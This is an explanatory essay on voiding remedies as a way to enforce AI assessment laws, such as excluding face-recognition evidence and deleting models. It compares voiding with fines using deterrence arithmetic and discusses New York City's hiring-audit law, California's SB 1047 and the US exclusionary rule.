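# Voiding the results of noncompliant AI use as a way to enforce the rules

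## What voiding means and how it differs from a fine

A voiding remedy is an order or rule that cancels, bars from use or destroys what an unlawful process produced. The more usual legal response when an organisation breaks a rule is a fine. Voiding remedies already exist in several areas of law. A criminal court can refuse to hear evidence that police found in an illegal search, and a judge can cancel a permit because the agency skipped a required environmental study. Since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered several companies to destroy software models that they built from unlawfully obtained data.

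A growing number of laws require an organisation to assess an AI system before using it, and regulators often depend on what the organisation chooses to find and record. A fine for skipping the assessment may cost less than the system earns. Voiding would instead mean that results from a system nobody had properly assessed did not count. Whether this threat makes organisations assess their systems more honestly depends a good deal on what they stand to lose and for which breach.

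### One deployment under five remedies

Suppose a city police force buys a face recognition system. An officer uploads a still from a shop's security camera, and the software compares it with a database of photographs of known people and returns a candidate list of the closest matches. The law requires an accuracy test before the first search, but nobody runs one. Over a year, officers make 400 searches and 30 arrests, and one of those arrested was nowhere near the crime. The vendor keeps the uploaded stills and trains the next version of its software on them.

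The missing test matters in practice. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, when police try to identify people from surveillance images, and that errors seem far more frequent for some groups. CBS News reported more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years (*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, 2026).

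A fine would cost the force money and leave all 30 arrests as they were. Something close to this happened in Sweden, where police employees used the app of Clearview AI, a US company that built its database by collecting face images from the internet. *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*, published by the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, reports that IMY fined the police SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000), partly because they had not carried out the required impact assessment. IMY also ordered the police to train staff, notify the people affected where confidentiality rules allowed, and have the data sent to Clearview erased as far as possible. None of the measures it announced stopped the police from using what they had learned from the searches.

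Damages go to an injured person, so in the imagined city the wrongly arrested man would be the obvious claimant. Such claims are now reaching US courts. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a detective proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Vizcay Osorio says the detective had him arrested for cheque fraud based only on a face match. The detective denies wrongdoing. The sums claimed can be much larger than the Swedish fine. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports a $10 million claim against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective.

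People whom the untested system identified correctly would find it harder to show a loss. A bill in the US Congress, the *Facial Recognition Act of 2025*, would solve that problem. Representative Ted Lieu and four colleagues introduced it in July 2025, and the House referred it to two committees. Anyone whom police identified, or tried to identify, in breach of the act could claim $50,000 per violation or the profits from it, whichever was greater. One successful $50,000 claim for each of the 400 searches would total $20 million. But police who had relied in good faith on a court order would have a complete defence.

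An order to stop would suspend a police force's searches until it had fixed the problem, but the old matches would stay in the case files. Under the Facial Recognition Act, for example, an agency whose annual audit uncovered a violation, such as a search without the required court order, would have to suspend all use of face recognition until it had corrected every violation.

A recall applies to the product, whoever is using it. In a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the law professor Margot Kaminski describes recalls as a range of increasingly severe measures, from warning labels and minor repairs to a halt in production and refunds. A pattern of hazardous defects in normal or foreseeable use triggers a recall, even if the maker did nothing wrong. The EU's AI Act gives authorities the power to recall and withdraw AI systems. A recall of the imagined software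 could take it away from every police force that had bought it, including any that had tested it carefully, but it would not reopen any arrests.

Voiding would take away the matches. The Facial Recognition Act would bar the results of an unlawful search, and any evidence derived from them, from trials, grand juries and administrative hearings. Prosecutors would have to prove the remaining 29 cases by other means or drop them, even if the software had picked the right person. Some of the people who benefited would be guilty, which is the standing objection to excluding evidence and doesn't really apply to a fine.

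### Decisions, evidence, datasets and models

The effect of voiding depends on what is voided. A voided decision, such as a refused benefit, a debt notice or a permit, loses its legal effect. When a US court voids a government agency's decision, lawyers call it vacatur. The agency can often decide the same matter again lawfully, so voiding may cause only delay and some embarrassment.

Under the exclusionary rule, courts in US criminal trials don't admit illegally obtained evidence or further evidence that police found by means of it. The evidence still exists, and police still know what they learned from it, such as a suspect's name. A police force that wanted only intelligence, and never meant to bring charges, would therefore lose very little.

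A dataset can be erased completely if someone can find all the copies. An outside company held the Swedish police's data, which probably explains why the order required erasure only as far as possible.

Trained models are harder to deal with. In machine learning, a program processes large amounts of data and adjusts numbers called weights until the model makes fewer errors at its task. The finished weights work without the data, so erasing the photographs doesn't remove what the model learned from them. Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes in *The Deletion Remedy* that the weights sometimes retain near-complete copies of training examples, which reappear in the model's output. An order for model deletion, also known as algorithmic disgorgement, therefore requires destroying the model along with the data. Engineers are also working on "unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of particular data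 and keep the rest of the model. Even after a model was deleted, arrests that police had made with its help would stand unless a court voided them too.

"Algorithmic disgorgement" is easily confused with disgorgement of profits, which is an order to pay money. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), an investment fraud case, the US Supreme Court limited disgorgement to net profits (*Ninth Circuit Decision Deepens Circuit Split on Whether SEC Can Seek Disgorgement*, a law firm's note on Mondaq). Under that rule, if the vendor had earned $3 million from searches of photographs it had no right to hold, and had spent $1 million running those searches, it would hand over $2 million and keep its software.

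Deleting a model or excluding a face match transfers nothing to anyone, and no court has to put a price on either. This helps when the harm is a loss of privacy, which is notoriously hard to value, but it also removes a safeguard. Disgorgement must be proportionate to the unjust gain, and someone must show that the wrong caused the gain. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion in its current American form requires neither, and so is not really disgorgement. The distinction matters because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that one of the FTC's main powers to go to court does not extend to recovering past profits. As Kaminski explains in Jotwell, Wilf-Townsend's reading might leave model deletion available to the agency, because it is an order about future conduct rather than a demand for money.

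### Taint

Voiding would be easy to evade if it covered only the first product of a breach. Police could give up the face match but keep the stolen watch they found when the match led them to search the suspect's flat. Taint is the legal link that makes later products of a breach unusable too. In the imagined city, it could extend from the face search to the match, the arrest and the watch, and separately from the uploaded stills to the vendor's dataset and its new model.

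How much evidence is voided depends on the test for what counts as derived. The Facial Recognition Act uses a causal test, under which evidence is derived from face recognition if the government would not have had it otherwise, however long the chain of events in between. The definition ends with a garbled clause that was presumably meant to exempt evidence police would inevitably have found by other means. If a witness had independently named the thief, the watch could probably still be used as evidence.

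The FTC's model deletion orders rely on origin instead. The first, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019, covered any algorithm that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the illicit data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. If ten of the million pictures behind the vendor's new model were unlawful, the vendor would have to delete the model, even if it would have worked just as well without them and the vendor didn't know they were there. An origin test is much simpler to apply because nobody has to work out what ten pictures contributed to a model, but the loss may bear no relation to the wrong.

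Taint also explains only some of the calls for deletion. Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, distinguishes two remedies that, as Kaminski reports in Jotwell, "share the same mechanics". Data-based deletion responds to how a model was made. If the vendor trained its software on photographs that it took unlawfully, the software is tainted even if it is accurate. Use-based deletion responds to what a model does. If the vendor had licensed every photograph but the software kept picking out innocent people, the case for destroying it would rest on that harm. Lee traces data-based deletion to the principle that wrongdoers should not keep their gains, and use-based deletion to consumer protection, which makes it much like a product recall. She doubts that either kind of deletion often burdens the party at fault, because many firms may contribute to one AI system.

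The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a framework for lawsuits over social media and chatbots, draws the line elsewhere. It puts data deletion and disgorgement under harm prevention, in the same category as safer default settings. Lee's distinction is more useful here because it helps identify a case that fits neither of its categories. A police force can break the law by failing to test a model, even if the model has clean training data and a good record in use. Barring any results the force obtained before the model is tested would fit that breach much better than destroying the model.

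### Assessments and the ways they fail

A pre-deployment assessment is a required test or written study of an AI system's accuracy, risks or effects, completed before anyone uses the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, is often responsible for the assessment but may know much less about the system than the developer that built it.

An accuracy test measures how often a system is wrong. The Facial Recognition Act would require independent testing before police began using a new system. It would also require two kinds of yearly test. The first is a benchmark run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory. The second is "operational testing" of the complete system as officers use it in the field, with realistic images, the usual settings and the people who review the matches. A system can do well on the benchmark and badly in the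 field if officers feed it blurred stills. A bias audit compares results across groups, for instance by checking whether false matches are more common for women or for one ethnic group. New York City requires bias audits for some hiring software.

Impact assessments are written studies. In a data protection impact assessment, which European law requires for high-risk uses of personal data, the organisation describes what it will do with the data, why it needs to, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how it will reduce those risks. The EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies and certain private deployers of high-risk systems, which covers who will be affected and who will oversee the system. A written judgement that a risk is "low" is much harder to prove false than the result of an accuracy test, which an outsider with the same software and images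 can rerun.

A deployer can breach the duty by making no assessment, a careless one or a dishonest one. A missing assessment is the easiest to prove, because it only requires checking whether the document exists. The Swedish police had none. Proving carelessness requires a standard for adequate work. For example, a force that tested its system on sharp passport photographs and then used it on night-time camera footage would have a report to show, but the report would be nearly worthless. Proving dishonesty requires evidence of what someone knew, such as that the force had measured a high rate of false matches and left the figure out.

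Courts also have to decide whether a faulty account made any difference. The Kentucky judge in Osorio's case saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion, ID Tech reported. That dispute is about what a detective told a court, not about a test of the software, but courts could face the same question with a faulty test. A court could void a result only if an honest assessment would have led to a different decision, or it could void the result even if the decision would have been the same, to uphold the duty itself.

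Deployers' behavior will depend on which breaches void their results. If only a missing assessment does, deployers can protect themselves by filing a thin report, and many will. If careless work does too, they have a reason to test properly, but also to write as little as possible about the weaknesses they find, since every admission could help an opponent attack the results. A rule against dishonesty directly targets the temptation to hide weaknesses, but it is the hardest of the three to enforce because the evidence is usually in the deployer's own files.

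## Fines and voiding compared, with New York City's hiring law as a test

Whether a deployer looks honestly for weaknesses in its system depends partly on what it would lose by being honest and what it risks by evading. Economists have analysed such choices since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats a would-be offender as weighing the gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine and a 50% chance of a $200,000 fine both cost $100,000 on average. Becker's reasoning favours heavy fines and few inspections, because inspectors are expensive and raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later examined cases that limit this advice, such as when offenders can't pay or courts punish the innocent.

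The same reasoning applies to voiding, except that the penalty equals whatever the unlawful deployment is still worth when the order takes effect, rather than an amount the legislature chose.

### What honesty costs

Suppose an AI system is worth B to its deployer over its lifetime, and an honest assessment costs c. With probability q, the assessment finds a serious problem, and the deployer loses L because it has to delay the system, repair it or give up some uses. Assessing the system honestly therefore costs the deployer c + qL on average.

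If the deployer skips the assessment, the regulator catches it with probability p. On average, a fine of F then costs the deployer pF, and a voiding order costs it pvB, where v is the share of the system's value B still left to destroy when the order takes effect. A fine deters evasion if pF > c + qL, and voiding deters it if pvB > c + qL.

Suppose a system is worth $100 million, an assessment costs $2 million, and the assessment has a one-in-five chance of finding a problem that would cause a $40 million loss. Complying honestly then costs an average of $10 million ($2 million plus a fifth of $40 million). If the regulator catches three in ten evaders, deterring evasion takes a fine of more than $33.3 million or a voiding order that destroys more than a third of the system's value. Cheaper assessments would help only a little, because even a free one would leave an average cost of $8 million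 from the risk of finding a problem.

The share v shrinks with time. If the system earns its $100 million evenly over five years, an order at the end of the third year destroys 40% of the value, which is enough to deter. An order a year later destroys 20%, which is too little, and a long appeal could easily cause that delay. An order that also cancels past results can offset some of this decline, for instance if an agency has to refund the debts it collected.

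Voiding has an advantage over a fixed fine because the penalty grows with the deployment. For a system worth $1 billion with a possible loss of $400 million, honesty costs $82 million and the necessary fine rises to $273 million. A voiding order would still need to destroy only about 27% of the system's value, and the legislature wouldn't have to guess in advance how much such systems earn. But voiding may not deter evasion in small deployments. If the system is worth $5 million and the possible loss is $2 million, but the assessment still costs $2 million, honesty costs $2.4 million. A 30% chance of losing the entire system has an expected cost of only $1.5 million, so the deployer does better to evade.

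### The ceiling on voiding

A fine can in principle be any size, but a voiding order can't destroy more than the whole system. Voiding the $100 million system therefore deters evasion only if the regulator catches more than one evader in ten.

| Chance of catching an evader | Fine needed to deter | Share of the system's value an order must destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over $20 million | over 20% |
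| 30% | over $33.3 million | over 33% |
| 15% | over $66.7 million | over 67% |
| 10% | over $100 million | no order is enough |
| 5% | over $200 million | no order is enough |

Fines also have a ceiling in practice, because legislatures rarely allow a $200 million fine for a missing document. But a legislature can raise that ceiling by amending the law. The ceiling on voiding rises only if inspection improves, complying honestly costs less, or the order also takes away something besides the system. A government probably can't save on inspectors by threatening to void results.

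### Sham assessments, mistakes and self-reporting

Skipping the assessment is the crudest way to evade the rule. A deployer could instead spend $200,000 on a thin report that looks compliant and cuts the chance of detection from 30% to 5%. A fine would then have to exceed $196 million to make honest compliance, at $10 million, the cheaper choice. No voiding order would be enough, because a 5% chance of losing the system's full $100 million value brings the expected cost of the sham to only $5.2 million. If inspectors could rerun the test and so caught one sham in five, the thresholds would fall to a $49 million fine or the loss of 49% of the system's value. Auditors face a similar problem when companies must prove they have removed data from a trained model.

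Regulators also make mistakes, and some honest deployers will lose their results because an official misread a technical report. If this happens with probability r, honesty no longer removes the threat completely. What deters is the difference between the two risks, so p − r replaces p in both conditions. With r at 10%, a fine has to exceed $50 million, or an order has to destroy more than half of the system's value. With r at 20%, even destroying all of it on the first day would only make evasion and honesty equally costly. (For voiding this slightly overstates the problem, since an honest deployer that has already given up $40 million has less left to lose.)

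Sham assessments and mistaken penalties are worse together than either is alone. If 5% of shams and 5% of honest assessments end in a penalty, a larger penalty gives deployers no more reason to be honest, because honest deployers face it just as often. This is true of both fines and voiding.

Reporting a flaw also harms the deployer. Suppose disclosure brings lawsuits and lost customers worth another $25 million. The average cost of honesty then rises from $10 million to $15 million, and the thresholds rise to a $50 million fine or half of the system's value.

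These averages apply to a deployer that has not yet run the test. Once it has found the flaw, reporting it means a certain loss of $65 million, while hiding it costs an average of at most $30 million (30% of $100 million). The deployer will therefore hide the flaw whatever share of the system an order would destroy. It would do so even without the lawsuits, when reporting would cost $40 million. The threat of an order may therefore lead a deployer to run the test but not to publish the result. A fine could make it publish, but with the lawsuits the fine would have to exceed $217 million.

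Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed a partial solution in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Offenders who report themselves pay slightly less than the average penalty they would face if they kept quiet. With a 30% chance of a $40 million fine, that would be just under $12 million. Offenders then do better to come forward, the average penalty for the offence hardly changes, and the regulator doesn't have to search for those who confess. For AI, the equivalent might be to let a deployer that reports a flaw keep the system running during repairs. If the repairs cost $15 million and the report couldn't be the basis for a lawsuit, the deployer would do better to report the flaw than hide it as long as an order would destroy more than half of the system's value.

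This leniency needs limits. If disclosure protects deployers, some will disclose everything, as some patent applicants do, and leave the regulator to find the flaw that matters.

### Deployers that can't pay, or pay with public money

A start-up may have a system worth $100 million in future sales and only $20 million in the bank. If $20 million is all the state can collect, a 30% chance of a fine, however large, has an expected cost of at most $6 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of honesty. The start-up might borrow to pay a larger fine, but lenders would be wary of a system that a regulator had just found unlawful. Voiding takes the future sales directly, so the penalty doesn't depend on how much cash the start-up has. This is probably the best argument for voiding in an industry with many young companies.

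Public bodies can usually pay a fine, but the money doesn't come from the people who decide whether to run the assessment. When the Swedish police were fined over Clearview AI, for example, the money only moved from one part of the state to another. A voiding order takes away something officials may value more than their budget, such as a conviction or a permit. How much this deters them depends on what their superiors reward. Officers who earn promotion by making arrests may not mind much if the cases later collapse, and some police have lied about how they found evidence so that courts would admit it. The public also bears part of the burden of voiding, for instance when an agency has to repeat its work.

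### What New York City requires of employers

New York City uses fines to enforce a required assessment of AI. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or recommends candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

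The bias audit must cover sex and ethnicity. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 52%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. US officials who enforce discrimination law have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests a selection method may be discriminatory.

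Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer whose tool scored 0.5 could keep using it under Local Law 144 as long as it published the figure, which rejected applicants and their lawyers could then read. In the calculation above, the law itself imposes almost no L, but disclosure may expose the employer to large losses.

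The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright, Muenster and colleagues calculate in *Null Compliance* that the theoretical maximum is $547,500 a year, or $1,500 for each of 365 days. They note that the maximum could be higher because the law doesn't make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

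With a 30% chance of detection, an employer facing the maximum yearly fine would pay about $164,000 on average. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, for software that automatically rejected older applicants. An employer that already has an unfavorable audit could reasonably decide that the city's fine is the smaller risk. Wright and colleagues suspect that some lawyers tell employers this.

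### Why a missing audit proved nothing

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as if they were looking for work. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, checking its website and its profiles on two job sites. Across 391 employers, Wright and colleagues confirmed 18 posted audits and 13 posted notices, and 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

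The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how heavily their recruiters relied on the score. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Others may have emailed their notices to applicants, or posted an audit on a page that the students never found.

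Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. To establish a violation in New York, somebody had to prove both that the audit was missing and that the employer needed one, and the evidence of that need was inside the employer's hiring process. A threat to void the results would have faced the same difficulty.

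The audits that employers did post looked suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though the employer may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

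The calculation predicts this behavior from a deployer that knows about a flaw. The evidence is indirect, since nobody outside these companies has seen the missing audits. The law also seems to have discouraged some use of the tools. One employer told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York.

A posted audit wasn't necessarily a good one. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

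Missing information about applicants was a common weakness. In the city's own example, the tool assessed 250 people whose sex or ethnicity was unknown, and the rules leave them out of the ratios. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the ratio would fall from 0.84 to below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues show that many real tools could fail this rule once the missing data are taken into account.

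They also criticise the law's measure for tools that give scores, which is the share of each group scoring above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants learns little from this measure, since a tool could put equal shares of men and women above the median and still fill the top of the list with men. An audit with either weakness can comply fully with the law, so employers in New York often had no need to fake an audit when a real one could be nearly as uninformative.

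### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner told a City Council committee that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. She described an "education-first approach" and said that few people had complained.

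The State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, found another explanation for the lack of complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

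The Comptroller's audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025 and was published in December 2025, also checked the department's own reviews. The department had examined 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditors' independence, the data and how the results were posted. The department had even less chance of catching employers that had published nothing.

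If an employer faced a 1-in-32 chance of a full year's maximum penalty, evasion would cost it about $17,000 a year on average. That might be less than the price of an audit, even before counting the risk of having to publish bad results.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints and review audits more carefully. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff thought the department had that power and rarely used it.

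The same department can obtain large penalties when a breach is easier to see. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, its lawsuit against an employment agency over illegal advance fees ended in an order for $2,266,500 in civil penalties and more than $979,600 for the customers. People who have paid an illegal fee know they paid it, but people rejected by an unaudited tool usually don't know that the tool rejected them.

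Local Law 144 is a poor test of fines in general because it combined small fines, a very low chance of detection and a duty that employers could often avoid by deciding that the law didn't cover them. Voiding might have given employers more to lose, but the chance of detection was probably far too low for the threat to work.

Stricter enforcement may soon provide a better test. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a much more aggressive department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and the law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use before the department asks. If more employers post audits over the next year or two while the fines stay the same, the most likely reason will be better detection.

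### What voiding would do to the person hired

Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs, and the employer ranks them with a tool that nobody has audited. A regulator finds out six months later. Cancelling the ten hires would punish ten people who did nothing wrong, some of whom left other jobs to take these. US courts in discrimination cases have usually been unwilling to remove an innocent employee to make room for a victim. They have preferred to make the employer offer the victim the next vacancy and pay compensation until then.

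Cancelling the 990 rejections would be kinder to the people hired, but the rejected applicants would be reconsidered for jobs that were no longer open. The employer would also lose little. The tool's main benefit was saving recruiters time, and that time has already been saved, so v is close to zero.

A narrower rule could void the scores but keep the hires in place. The employer would have to screen applicants again for any post still open and couldn't reuse the old rankings for later vacancies or promotions. This would matter most to employers that recruit year-round, such as large retailers, and very little to an employer that had filled its only vacancy.

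Courts could also refuse to let an employer rely on unaudited scores when it defends a discrimination claim. A rejected applicant's lawyer would then have a reason to ask whether an audit existed, which might raise the chance of detection without adding inspectors. Local Law 144 may already allow something like this, because it lets the city's lawyers seek court orders to comply "or such other relief as may be appropriate".

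### Deletion and fines for the largest AI models

California considered a much harsher penalty for developers of the most powerful AI models: deletion of the model. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required them to assess whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under the March draft, a court could order a developer to delete both the model and its weights, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still listed deletion among the possible orders in July.

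However, the March draft allowed deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that had skipped its assessment, or lied in it, could keep its model as long as neither occurred, so this was use-based deletion rather than a penalty for dishonest assessment. It would also have been a weak deterrent on its own. If an untested model had a 2% chance of causing harm that triggered deletion, the developer of a $100 million model would lose only $2 million on average, well below the $10 million cost of honesty in the earlier example.

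Other parts of the bill dealt with honesty more directly. Developers had to certify their safety determinations under penalty of perjury, so an individual who lied could face prosecution. Under the March draft, a developer that made a good-faith error still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. This resembles Kaplow and Shavell's discount for self-reporting, although having to shut the model down could make the discount small.

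The April text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) treated a determination as unreasonable if it overlooked a foreseeable risk, including one that another developer of a comparable model had already identified. It also required developers that had to write a safety protocol to describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which would have made shams easier to catch. In June, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed adding outside audits from 2028.

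The bill's early drafts also allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million of such costs, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million. With a 30% chance of detection, even the higher fine would cost $9 million on average, just less than the cost of honesty in the example. The Assembly passed the bill in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it the following month (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

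The laws that followed have much smaller fines. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed allowed up to $10 million and $30 million. The act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with revenue of at least $500 million, according to a guide by the vendor GLACIS (2026).

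For a company of that size, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Several violations could cost more, but a single first violation in either state would cost a developer half as much as the $2 million assessment in the example, even if the regulator were certain to discover it.

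## The exclusion of illegally obtained evidence and its measured effects

Federal police in the United States have risked losing illegally obtained evidence since 1914, and state and local police in every state have since 1961, so researchers have had decades to look for the effects. The exclusionary rule also eases the detection problem that weakened New York's hiring law. A defendant facing prison usually knows that police searched him, and his lawyer has a strong reason to check whether the search was legal.

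The rule enforces the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. For some searches, especially of homes, police normally need a warrant from a judge. To get one, they must show "probable cause", which is roughly good grounds to expect evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. A warrant application is therefore a kind of advance assessment, written by an officer who knows more than the judge who reads it.

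### From Weeks to Mapp

In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), police arrested a man and searched his house, both without a warrant, and took his letters and papers. He asked for them back, but prosecutors used them against him at trial. As Lee recounts in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the trial court should have returned the letters and kept them out of evidence.

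Six years later the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with derived evidence. Federal agents had unlawfully seized a lumber company's books. A court made them return the books, but prosecutors had kept copies and used them to demand the originals by subpoena. When the company refused, the trial court fined it $250 and ordered Frederick Silverthorne to jail until he complied. *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. U S* reversed that judgment because the government could not use knowledge it had gained by its own wrong. Lawyers now call derived evidence the "fruit of the poisonous tree".

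These decisions bound only the federal courts. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the states also had to respect the right against unreasonable searches, but it let them choose how to enforce it. *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) imposed the exclusionary rule on every state.

### Where the taint ends

Since the 1970s the U.S. Supreme Court has mostly narrowed the exclusionary rule. It has said that suppressing evidence "has always been our last resort, not our first impulse".

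Prosecutors can use evidence that police found illegally if police also obtained it from an independent source. Suppose officers break into a warehouse without a warrant and see drugs. They then get a warrant based entirely on an informant's earlier tip, and would have applied for it even if they had not broken in. The drugs they seize under the warrant are admissible.

Under the inevitable discovery doctrine, courts can admit illegally obtained evidence if it would have been found lawfully anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a murder suspect led police to a child's body after an officer had unlawfully questioned him. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence about the body because volunteers were already searching the area and would have found it.

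The attenuation exception lets prosecutors use evidence that police found because of a breach if the Court considers the connection too indirect to justify excluding it. In a Utah case, an officer unlawfully stopped a man, learned that he already had a valid warrant out for his arrest, arrested him and found drugs. The Court voted five to three to let prosecutors use the drugs. SCOTUSblog's *Utah v. Strieff* (2016) explains that the warrant weakened the connection between the stop and the evidence, and that the officer's misconduct was not flagrant.

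The good faith exception depends instead on whether the officer was at fault. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Court admitted evidence that police had found under a warrant, even though the judge should not have issued it because the application did not show probable cause. According to the law professor Dripps (2010), a defective warrant now leads to exclusion only if the officer lied in the application, the judge took sides, or the application was so weak that a well-trained officer would have noticed. The article *Police Ignorance and (Un)Reasonable Fourth Amendment Exclusion* (2022) describes good faith as one of the most frequently invoked doctrines in criminal cases.

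Under *Leon*, the consequences therefore depend on how an assessment fails. Police who search a home without a warrant, or lie to get one, still risk losing the evidence, while those whose application was merely careless usually keep it.

Two later decisions, both by five votes to four, went further. In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), officers with a valid warrant entered a house without properly announcing themselves. The Court admitted the gun and drugs they found, which they would also have found after a lawful entry. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man on a warrant that no longer existed but was still in another county's records. The Court held that exclusion requires deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances "recurring or systemic negligence". Such negligence could matter for software, since an untested program can repeat the same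 error every day.

A defendant can object only to a search that violated his own rights. If police illegally search one gang member's flat, they may still be able to use what they find against the other members.

### Deterrence or taking back a gain

The narrowing follows from the Court's view that the rule exists to deter illegal searches. In 1965 it refused to apply *Mapp* to old convictions, because freeing those prisoners could not deter searches that had already happened. In later cases it weighed the deterrent benefit of exclusion against the loss of reliable evidence. The majority in *Herring* accepted that exclusion might have some deterrent effect but decided that this did not justify excluding the evidence.

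William Heffernan, a scholar of criminal law, offered a different account in 2000. According to Lee, Heffernan sees exclusion as a form of disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up the gains from the wrong. An embezzler who invests $100,000 of his employer's money in a property now worth $150,000 may have to hand over the whole property. On this account, police who search unlawfully must likewise give up the evidence the search produced, except that nobody receives it.

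Heffernan views the causal exceptions as part of the rule because they separate evidence the state gained through the breach from evidence it already had or would have obtained anyway. Regulators who order the deletion of AI models face the same tracing problem. The good-faith exception fits the rule less well, because an officer's honest mistake still leaves the state holding evidence it had no right to take.

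The disgorgement account also exposes a weakness in exclusion as a deterrent. Suppose police carry out ten unlawful searches that each produce useful evidence, and courts exclude the evidence from six. The police still gain from the other four. *Forgotten Points in the “Exclusionary Rule” Debate*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, calls "deterring" an odd word for a rule that only takes away some of the benefits of a violation.

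Dripps likewise describes exclusion as less a penalty for illegality than a "bounty for legality", and sets out the incentives in a formula. In simplified form, a police chief who cares only about controlling crime will want a search if

N + E(1 − x) ≥ C.

Here N is what the search is worth apart from any trial, such as getting a gun off the street. E is the value of the evidence in court, x is the chance that a judge excludes it, and C is the cost in officers' time and expected damages.

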